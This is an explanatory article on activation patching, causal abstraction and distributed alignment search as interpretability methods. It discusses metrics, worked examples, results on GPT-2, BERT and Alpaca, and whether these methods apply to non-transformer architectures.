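# Causal abstraction and activation interventions as interpretability for any neural architecture

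## Changing a network's internal values to find out how it computes

Activation patching is a method for studying how a neural network computes its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with values recorded on another input, and observes how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers have applied activation patching mostly to transformers, the architecture behind most large language models.

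Future models may not be transformers. Some language models already replace some or all of the transformer's components, and AI systems may one day design architectures that no human has proposed. Much of what researchers know about the parts of a transformer would then be of little use. Activation patching is a natural candidate for studying such models, because it needs only a network that computes intermediate values and a way to overwrite them. But the understanding researchers gain from it may not carry over as easily as the operation itself.

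### The parts of a network

A computational graph represents a neural network's calculation as a set of intermediate values and the operations that compute each value from earlier ones. An activation is an intermediate value for a given input, often a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Activations change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use often, has 12 layers. At each token position, every layer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream. The model computes its prediction for the next token from this vector at the last position. A site is a place in the network where a researcher can intervene, such as layer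 5 at the third token.

Architectures differ in how they move information between positions. A transformer uses attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and uses them to combine information from those tokens. Between the attention steps, small networks called MLPs process each position separately. A recurrent model keeps a memory of fixed size, the recurrent state, and updates it token by token. Information from an early token can affect how the model processes a later one only if it is still in that memory.

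Mamba is a prominent example of a state space model, which is a type of recurrent model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) describes its layers as a combination of convolutions, gates and state space modules, with no attention heads or MLPs. Like a transformer's layers, they add their outputs to a residual stream, so Mamba is not as unfamiliar to transformer researchers as a new architecture could be. Hybrid models mix recurrent layers with attention layers. *LatentPort* (2026) passes the recurrent memory built up by a 4-billion-parameter hybrid model to a 9-billion-parameter one, which continues without processing the text again.

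### The procedure

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know where in Mamba a fact becomes available during a run. One of their prompts is "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model completes with "basketball". They paired it with the same prompt about Pelé, for which the answer is "soccer". The Jordan prompt is the source input, which supplies the replacement activation, and the Pelé prompt is the base input, on which the intervention takes place. The experiment then runs as follows:

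1. Run the network on the source input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the base input and note the probability of "basketball", which should be low.
3. Run the base input again. At the chosen site, overwrite the activation with the stored one, and let the network compute everything after that as usual.
4. Compare the new probability of "basketball" with the one from step 2.

If "basketball" has become more likely, the activation at that site carries information that distinguishes Jordan from Pelé, and that information affects later computation. Repeating the experiment at every layer and position maps where the information is at each stage. Sharma and colleagues averaged such maps over 400 facts.

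The overwriting in step 3 distinguishes this method from probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property from the activations. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Patching directly tests whether the network uses an activation, because overwriting one that nothing downstream depends on doesn't change the output.

A raw change in probability is hard to compare across facts, because the model is more confident about some than about others. Sharma and colleagues therefore divide it by the gap between the two ordinary runs, which gives the normalised indirect effect:

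(p_patched − p_base) / (p_source − p_base)

Suppose the model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.8 on the source input, 0.1 on the base input and 0.5 in the patched run. The effect is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or about 0.57, so the patch closes 57% of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch left the base probability unchanged, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source probability. The ratio is informative only when the gap is large, which is one reason to use facts the model gets right.

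Probability has a known weakness as a measure of an intervention's effect. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and then converts the logits into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

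*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows that the choice of metric can affect which components patching finds. In a name-completion task, GPT-2 small has two attention heads that make the correct answer less likely, and patching scored by probability missed one of them. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the base run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching scored by logit difference found both heads. But logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model tends to lower the wrong answer's logit, which looks like progress towards the right answer.

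### Restoring and destroying information

In the Jordan example, the patch restores information that the base run lacks. Patches like this show which activations are sufficient to bring the behaviour back. To find which activations are necessary to keep it, a researcher can instead run the Jordan prompt as the base, insert activations from the Pelé prompt, and check which replacements ruin the answer.

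Restoring information and destroying it can give different results for the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that takes input from two others, A and B. If C needs the right information from both, restoring A alone has no effect because B still holds the wrong value, but destroying either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, but destroying A alone has no effect because B still supplies the information. In this second case, a researcher who only destroyed information, one component at a time, would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

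This kind of backup occurs in trained transformers. When researchers disable a head in GPT-2 small that copies the correct name to the output, another head partly replaces it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, so only about 30% of the component's contribution was visible.

A high restoration score is also less informative at a late site than in the middle of the network. An activation near the end already contains the results of most earlier steps, so restoring it brings back all of those results at once. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider the strong effects in Mamba's last layers, at the final token, unsurprising.

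### What to put in place of the original value

The simplest intervention replaces an activation with zero. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares such ablations to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a loss of ability after damage to a brain region suggests that the region was involved. Zero has no special meaning in a network, so some researchers use the average activation over many inputs instead. Both methods are imprecise. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a location, and which landmark it concerns. Replacing them can make the answer wrong by removing any of this information.

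Taking activations from a second natural prompt lets the researcher choose what to vary. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes the language. The result concerns only the difference between the two prompts, so it will not reveal components that respond the same way to both, however much the behaviour depends on them.

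Early work on factual recall added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda reran that experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. Noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, but the peak almost vanished when they instead replaced the subject with a different one. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

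Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct completion is "Mary". The heads that copy the name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", these heads shift their attention to "John" and otherwise behave normally. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads fully recovered the normalised logit difference after the name swap (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in one small model. But the concern that noise puts a network into states that training never prepared it for would apply to a recurrent model too.

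Even when a patch uses activations from natural inputs, it can produce an activation that the network never computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can happen when a patch replaces only part of an activation. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs form a disc of radius r around the origin, with two of them on its edge at (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and so outside the disc. This may be harmless, if later layers ignore the difference, or it may produce the right answer by a route the network never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, rarely saw the second outcome in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models.

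Whole-state patching replaces the entire activation at a site. This avoids unnatural mixtures within that activation, but the other values in the run still come from a different input. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies such swaps to transformers that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, warns that replacing a whole state may carry over several properties at once. Distributed alignment search addresses this by learning which part of an activation to replace.

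### From drug trials to language models

The reasoning behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on their health from its indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this analysis to language models, with neurons and attention heads in place of the aspirin.

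Researchers studying gender bias found that after "The nurse said that", a model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", it gave "she" 2.4% and "he" 31.5%. To measure the indirect effect through one component, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that component to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". On one set of test sentences, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them.

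Networks are unusually good subjects for causal experiments because a researcher can run the same network on the same sentence under any intervention. A doctor, by contrast, cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

Researchers have also used this approach on networks other than transformers. Vig and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues altered the hidden states of a recurrent language model to study subject-verb agreement. Later work used the method under several names, including causal tracing and resample ablation. Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms.

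Activation patching remains in wide use. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanges activations between a base language model and its fine-tuned version, which differ in how they judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In OLMo 2, exchanging activations at the positions after the text transferred this difference from layer 12 onward, but exchanging them at the text itself did not transfer it at any layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) patches single neurons in a network that decodes speech from recordings of brain activity. It describes the intervention by treating the decoder simply as a composition of modules.

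### What carries over to another architecture

The procedure stores an activation from one run, writes it into a second run in place of the original value, and lets the computation continue. These steps don't depend on attention, layers or tokens, so the procedure should work on any architecture with a computational graph whose values one can read and set.

The formal theory is just as general. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism that computes each variable from the others. Any network that can be written as a graph fits this definition, whoever or whatever designed it. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant.

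Some other tools lack this generality. Attention knock-out, for instance, blocks information from passing from one token to another through a particular attention head. Mamba has no attention heads, so Sharma and colleagues could only approximate the experiment.

Being able to patch a network's activations does not settle what a researcher may conclude from the result. Suppose patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5. Researchers explaining the whole mechanism will usually assume that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head behaved differently. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one site at a time generally cannot test this assumption.

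They also show that the blind spot depends on the operation connecting the two sites. In their idealised setting, which summarises each site by a single number, single-site patching can miss even a simple product of the two numbers if the connection is affine (multiplication by a constant plus an offset). If the connection is a normalisation step, patching can miss only polynomial interaction terms of degree 5 or higher. With the softmax and gated connections they analyse, it misses no polynomial interaction. The same experiment can therefore rule out different rival explanations in networks built from different operations.

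Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs of trained models (GPT-2 small and two Qwen models) and found that single-site patching always gave some evidence of the interactions they considered, but the evidence was usually weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together. They then tested the assumption directly on a pair of connected heads in GPT-2 small. The assumption held well, since changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They regard this result as exploratory, and it concerns only attention heads in a transformer.

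## How causal abstraction and distributed alignment search work

Activation patching can show that a site matters to a network's answer, but an explanation usually also claims that the activation there represents some quantity and that later layers use it as that quantity. Causal abstraction makes such a claim testable. The researcher writes the proposed explanation as a small algorithm, makes matching interventions on the algorithm and the network, and checks whether both give the same result. Distributed alignment search (DAS) helps with the hardest part, finding where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

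### Algorithms and networks as causal models

Algorithms and networks are both causal models in the sense of Geiger and colleagues, with a mechanism F_X for each variable X. In a network, the variables are real-valued activations, and the weights determine the mechanisms. In an algorithm, a variable might be "the first two objects match", which is either True or False.

An input fixes the input variables, and the mechanisms then determine the values of all the others. Together, these values are called a total setting. When an intervention replaces the mechanism F_X with a constant, the variables that depend on X are recomputed from the new value. A researcher can make an interchange intervention on either an algorithm or a network by setting X to the value it has under the source input.

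The theory covers very different kinds of computation. For example, Geiger and colleagues apply it to bubble sort on lists of any length, which requires infinitely many variables. Interchange interventions require a model without cycles, but a recurrent network meets this requirement if the researcher treats its state at each token as a separate variable.

### When an algorithm abstracts a network

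Call the network L, for low level, and the algorithm H, for high level. Comparing them takes two maps. The map τ translates a total setting of the network into a total setting of the algorithm, and the map ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Both may be partial, since most of what one could do to a network has no counterpart in the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

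τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I))

Here L_I is the network under intervention I, and Solve gives the total setting that results. Intervening on the network, running it, and translating the outcome (the left side) must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it (the right side).

Constructive abstraction adds to this equation the requirement that each of the algorithm's variables correspond to a particular part of the network. Each variable X gets its own set of neurons, no two sets overlap, and a function π_X computes the value of X from its set. Geiger and colleagues prove that every such assignment amounts to three simplifications of the network: dropping the neurons that match no variable, merging each remaining set into a single variable, and collapsing that variable's many numerical values into the few that the algorithm distinguishes.

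The equation covers interventions, so researchers can use it to distinguish algorithms that give the same output for every input. For example, "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)" are always equal, but only the first computes "A and B" as an intermediate variable. Setting that variable to the value it takes on another input has predictable effects, which researchers can look for in the network.

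### A worked example

The usual teaching example is hierarchical equality, (a = b) = (c = d). The input is four objects, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm computes Y1 = (a = b) and Y2 = (c = d), then returns whether Y1 equals Y2.

Take (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) as the base input and (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) as the source input, and replace Y1 in the base run with its value from the source run:

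| Run of the algorithm | Y1: left pair matches | Y2: right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | True | False | False |
| Source input | False | True | False |
| Base input with Y1 from the source | False | False | True |

The algorithm predicts True after the swap, although the answer to both original inputs is False. The network therefore cannot pass this test by ignoring the patch or copying the source input's answer.

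Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm. Two input neurons represent each object. In the first hidden layer, four neurons encode the difference between a and b, and another four encode the difference between c and d. The matching intervention patches the first four neurons from the source run into the base run. The later layers then receive values that indicate a mismatch in both pairs, so the network must output True. An output of False would be a counterexample to the claim that those four neurons correspond to Y1.

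Each pattern that the four neurons take on some input gets the value that Y1 has on that input, so the researcher doesn't have to decide by hand which activations mean True. Patterns that occur on no input get no value, so the definition doesn't cover interventions that use them. If two inputs give the same pattern but different values of Y1, the assignment is inconsistent and the abstraction fails.

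Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, so an intervention on one variable has 6,561 possible pairs of base and source. Intervening on Y1 and Y2 together, each with its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. The hand-built network matches the algorithm on all of them.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely agree with a simple algorithm everywhere, so researchers report how often they do. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. For one variable X and a set D of base–source pairs,

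IIA = (number of pairs in D where the two outputs agree after the swap) / (number of pairs in D)

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a graded measure of faithfulness. Formally, IIA is one case of approximate abstraction, for which the researcher chooses a similarity measure, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. IIA scores each pair of outputs as the same or different and takes the average. It is a weaker check than the equation for exact transformation because it ignores whether the intermediate variables also agree. If every base input is its own source, IIA measures only how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

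The score also depends on which base and source inputs the researcher pairs. In the three-shape task, a randomly drawn pair of objects matches a third of the time, so Y1 differs between base and source in 4/9 of cases. In the other 5/9, the swap should not change the answer. A patch with no effect would therefore score 56% on a network that solves the task, and an IIA of 60% would provide almost no evidence.

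### Variables that share neurons

Constructive abstraction assumes that each variable has neurons of its own. In trained networks, one neuron often helps represent several concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with a network that computes "x1 and x2", where 1 means True and 0 means False. Its two hidden neurons hold the input rotated by 20 degrees:

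h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network outputs True if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose a researcher guesses that h1 stands for x1. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping in x1 from the source makes both of the algorithm's inputs true, so it outputs True. But in the network, h1 from the source (0.60) plus h2 from the base (0.94) is 1.54, so it outputs False.

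The guess fails even though the hidden layer contains all the information the algorithm uses. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees makes its coordinates exactly x1 and x2. Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs True, as predicted.

The rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activation so that parts of it match the algorithm's variables. Because the map is invertible, it discards no information. A distributed interchange intervention applies the map, swaps the chosen coordinates, applies the inverse, and runs the rest of the network. The algorithm must then be a constructive abstraction of the re-expressed network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formally defines this distributed kind of abstraction. According to the paper,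 that definition was missing when researchers first introduced the intervention.

### How DAS learns a subspace

When the alignment map is a rotation, a short formula describes the swap. Let h_b and h_s be the activations at the chosen site on the base and source inputs, each a vector of d numbers. Let P be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. These directions span the subspace that is supposed to hold the variable. The patched activation is

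h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Multiplying the difference between the two activations by the transpose Pᵀ gives its coordinates along the k directions, and multiplying those by P turns them back into a vector of d numbers. Adding this vector to the base activation gives a result that matches the source inside the subspace and the base in every direction perpendicular to it.

Take h_b = (1, 0), h_s = (0, 2) and the single direction (1, 1)/√2:

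1. The difference h_s − h_b is (−1, 2).
2. Its component along the direction is (−1 + 2)/√2 = 1/√2.
3. Multiplying the direction by this component gives (0.5, 0.5).
4. Adding that to h_b gives (1.5, 0.5).

The new vector has the source's value, 2/√2, along (1, 1)/√2 and keeps the base's value, 1/√2, along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2. The intervention changes both neurons but only one of the two quantities they jointly encode. If k equals d, the formula returns h_s, which is whole-state patching.

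DAS finds P by gradient descent. For each base–source pair, the algorithm runs with its variable swapped, and its output becomes the label. The network then runs on the base input with the subspace swapped, and the loss measures how far its output is from the label:

loss = Σ CE(network's output after the subspace swap, algorithm's output after the variable swap)

The sum runs over the training pairs. CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the labelled answer a high probability. Training adjusts only P, not the network's weights, so DAS cannot teach the network the task by changing them. But it searches a large set of directions for those that yield the algorithm's answers, and it may select one that works only because the intervention activates a pathway the network does not normally use.

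The researcher chooses the site and, in standard DAS, the number of directions k. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how language models track pronouns, notes that finding k still requires a manual search. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies DAS to Llama's reasoning about cyclic concepts, learning a matrix with k columns while the model stays frozen.

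### The first results

In the first of the 2023 DAS experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network without attention on hierarchical equality until it solved the task perfectly. They represented each object by a random vector. They then compared three algorithms that also solve the task. One computes both comparisons, one computes only the left comparison before the final step, and one only stores the identity of the first object. The table gives the best IIA that DAS reached across two network sizes and several subspace sizes, and the best IIA from a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons in the first layer.

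| Algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Brute force, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Left comparison only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The answer is either True or False, so scores near 0.5 are close to chance. A search restricted to whole neurons would have missed the two comparisons almost entirely. The first two algorithms can both score high because the left-only algorithm is a less detailed version of the other. The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the pairs used to train the rotation.

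A subspace that seems to hold "a equals b" might instead hold a and b themselves, leaving later layers to compare them. Swapping the subspace would give the same outputs in either case. Geiger and colleagues therefore ran a second search inside the subspace for the identity of the first object. It reached an IIA of only about 0.5, which suggests the network had computed the comparison by that point.

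The same check changed how Geiger and colleagues interpreted their other experiment, in which they fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer transformer, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and negation reverses such relations. At layer 9, DAS found a perfect match (IIA 1.00) with an algorithm that has one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. But the subspace for the word relation contained a smaller one that carried the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that, despite the perfect IIA, the model was storing the two words and had not yet computed the relation between them.

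Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which answer at chance. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take this as a sign that DAS cannot construct new behaviour from random structure. The small-network result supports that reading, but the large-network result is a reason for caution, because DAS could steer the answers of networks that had learned nothing about the task.

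### Scaling to Alpaca

Large language models have activations with thousands of dimensions, so trying every subspace size is impractical. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size as well. It gives each coordinate of the rotated activation a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to mix in. Adjustable boundaries determine which coordinates get high weights. The transition at the boundaries sharpens steadily during training, and for the final evaluation every weight is set to exactly 0 or 1.

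Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and an amount, and Alpaca had to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. It answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four candidate algorithms at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and at each token from the amount onwards, learning a rotation matrix of 16.8 million numbers each time.

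| Algorithm's intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Amount above the lower limit? Amount below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

A score of 0.72 is only about 0.12 above what a random rotation achieves. The two algorithms that check the limits gain 0.36 to 0.40 over a random rotation.

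These are the highest scores across many sites and three runs, so some of the advantage could come from selection. Tests on new inputs are better evidence. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for the lower-limit algorithm with the range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then tested it without further training on 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. For the two-limit algorithm, IIA was still 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text before the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

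As a further control, the researchers ran Boundless DAS on an untrained model of the same design. It reached an IIA of up to 0.69, barely above the 0.66 that comes from always giving the most common answer. On the tests with changed inputs and instructions, its IIA fell to zero. These tests separated learned structure from chance structure much better than a high score on the original task alone would have.

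Wu and colleagues write that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure in the model, though perhaps not the only one. They add that a low IIA doesn't show that the structure is absent, because the network may encode the variable in a way that no rotation isolates, or the researcher may not have thought of the right algorithm.

### What a partial score means

Most results have an IIA between chance and 100%. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask how to interpret an IIA of 70%. The algorithm might be roughly right for all inputs, exactly right for some and wrong for others, or a misleading account of what the network does.

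Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and at each layer tested algorithms with different intermediate variables. Up to layer 4, DAS could find X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, it could find only the complete sum. Between those layers, the variables X + Y and Z fitted best but imperfectly. They suggest that X + Y fits better than the other partial sums because the model processes tokens from left to right, so it has access to X but not Z when it processes Y.

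The algorithm whose only variable is the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer. It doesn't explain how the model computes the sum, because its variable is the answer and the intervention site covered the residual stream at every token. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure both a hypothesis's faithfulness, which is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and its strength, which is the share of inputs to which it assigns an algorithm other than this trivial one.

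Their method builds a combined algorithm that uses different intermediate variables for different inputs. It first records whether swaps between each pair of inputs succeed under each candidate algorithm. It then assigns each candidate as many inputs as possible while keeping that candidate's IIA above a chosen threshold, and leaves the remaining inputs to the trivial algorithm. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, one combination covered 75% of the inputs with an IIA of 100%, while its components alone covered at most 50%. Another combination covered 88%, while its components alone covered less than half. Combining brought no benefit at the lower threshold of 0.8. Choosing the inputs after seeing which swaps succeed makes high scores easier to obtain, so the division must also predict the results of swaps on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

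Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add such a test. They draw a graph in which each point is an input that the network answers correctly, and connect two inputs if swaps succeed in both directions. They look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict a new input's group.

For one task, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C each compare two symbols in the prompt and are each true half the time. They used DAS to look for the final answer and found it at a site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. In the graph, one group consisted of inputs where "A and B" is false, so the answer is just C. The site appeared to carry only C, which would explain the imperfect IIA. If so, a swap gives the wrong result when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the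 two inputs. That happens in 3/16 of random pairs, so the expected IIA is 0.81, close to the measured value. Li and colleagues then applied the procedure again to "A and B" and separated A from B, which recovered the whole algorithm and ruled out the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B ten short descriptions of people filling containers with drinks, then asked it a question about one of them. They used whole-state patching at layer 15 to test the hypothesis that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant description in the list. Only 24% of the possible connections were present, and the successful group consisted mainly of questions about the first three descriptions and the last one. A classifier given only the position selected new inputs on which the IIA was 90%, and the IIA was 98% on inputs selected by a classifier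 that used features of the model's activations. The position hypothesis therefore describes the model well near the ends of the list but poorly in the middle.

A high IIA within a group can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts about it in Llama 3.1 8B, but the IIA was only 14.3%. Their procedure found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with IIAs of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a patch with no effect would also score well. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly fail, so they conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

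### What the researcher must supply

Applying causal abstraction to a network takes four choices that the formal definition leaves open:

1. **An algorithm.** It must specify the intermediate variables, their possible values, and how each depends on the others. DAS can only look for variables that someone has proposed. Li and colleagues can refine a hypothesis by studying its failures, but they too start from a given task and a candidate algorithm, and they describe the method as a structured search over programs.
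2. **A site.** The researcher must choose which activations to intervene on, for example the residual stream at layer 10 and the last token. In a transformer, earlier work suggests where to look. DAS searches within a site, so covering a whole network means repeating it at many sites.
3. **Input pairs.** Each pair consists of a base and a source (or several sources, if the intervention changes several variables), with the algorithm's output after the swap as the label. The network should solve the task on these inputs, and enough of the swaps should change the answer that a patch with no effect would score badly. Testing the result also takes pairs that DAS did not see in training.
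4. **A class of alignment maps.** The options range from selecting whole neurons, through rotations with a fixed or learned subspace size, to non-linear invertible functions. Rotations are enough if the linear representation hypothesis is true, meaning that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations. Geiger and colleagues consider that assumption too restrictive for a general theory and allow any invertible map. But the class needs some limit, because a theorem shows that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network.

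## The main views on architecture-independent interpretability

A researcher applying DAS to a new architecture can reuse the algorithm and the input pairs, since both describe the task, but has to choose the site and the class of alignment maps again because these concern the network. Interpretability researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a method works on a new architecture. Much of the debate is in forum posts and comments.

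Researchers mean different things by generality. Black-box methods require only a way to choose inputs and read outputs, whereas activation patching and DAS also require access to activations. Some researchers reserve the term "model-agnostic" for black-box methods. Others object that a method can use a network's internals and still work on any architecture. They expect such methods to be necessary for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

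### Preparing for models that are not transformers

The most direct argument for interpretability methods that work on any architecture is that the first AI system capable of causing a catastrophe may have a different architecture from today's language models. Researchers would then be unable to rely on their knowledge of transformers when they most needed it, and they might have little time to develop new tools.

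The strength of this argument depends on how likely such a change is and how hard it would be to adapt existing methods afterwards. The likelihood is very uncertain. Work on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions, gives some idea of the difficulty. Common interpretability software assumes a stack of attention blocks that process a sequence of tokens, and it has no way to represent actions or simulated futures. Researchers therefore rewrite their code for each new world model and report results in terms specific to that model, which makes the results hard to compare. World models are still neural networks, so adapting methods to a more radical change could be harder.

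Some researchers want a theory that would tell them what to look for in any architecture. In *The Plan* (2025), one of a series of annual forum posts on alignment, a researcher who signs as John aims for interpretability that "generalizes robustly". The next step would be to search an AI's internal concepts for one that describes a good goal and redirect the AI towards it.

John expects some concepts to be natural, meaning that the world makes them useful to any mind. The standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help any mind predict what the gas will do. An AI that predicts gases well would therefore have reason to represent these quantities, whatever its architecture.

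John considers the question of how trained networks represent such concepts wide open. A commenter on the post doubts that the approach covers human values, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them. If so, the concepts that matter most for alignment may be among the hardest to find in an unfamiliar AI.

A method that runs on every architecture would meet only part of this need. Researchers would also have to connect internal structures reliably to things people understand and make sure that no dangerous computation bypasses those structures. Causal abstraction helps with the connection because its algorithms have variables that people can read. But patching a few sites cannot rule out a bypass, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small show on a small scale.

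Critics of this approach reply that different kinds of AI will become dangerous at different times. If current architectures become dangerous first, they argue, researchers should learn to align those first, and success would give them time to work on later architectures.

A second reply is that many specialised methods use more general ideas. For example, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes a fact stored in a transformer by making a small, targeted change to one weight matrix. ROME depends on the transformer's design, but it combines two ideas that don't: intervening on activations to find where a computation happens, and editing weights by adding a rank-one matrix (the product of a column and a row of numbers).

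Some evidence supports this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers have adapted several techniques to recurrent models such as Mamba and to models that process both images and text, "with varying success". The techniques include knowledge editing and steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. These results make it less likely that a moderate change of architecture would make all existing interpretability techniques unusable. They are weaker evidence about a radical change, because Mamba, like transformers, has a residual stream.

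### A sign that a method has found the algorithm

A method's generality may also be evidence that it is sound. Some researchers expect large networks trained on the same data to learn somewhat similar algorithms, even if their architectures differ, and they want to understand those algorithms. If a method's definition doesn't mention attention heads or other components specific to one architecture, they take that as a weak sign that it identifies the algorithm rather than a detail of one implementation.

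In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the explanation "The network compares the left pair, compares the right pair, and then compares the results" could describe a transformer or a recurrent network, so it might carry over to a new architecture. The explanation "The third head in layer 2 attends to the second object" could only describe a model with attention.

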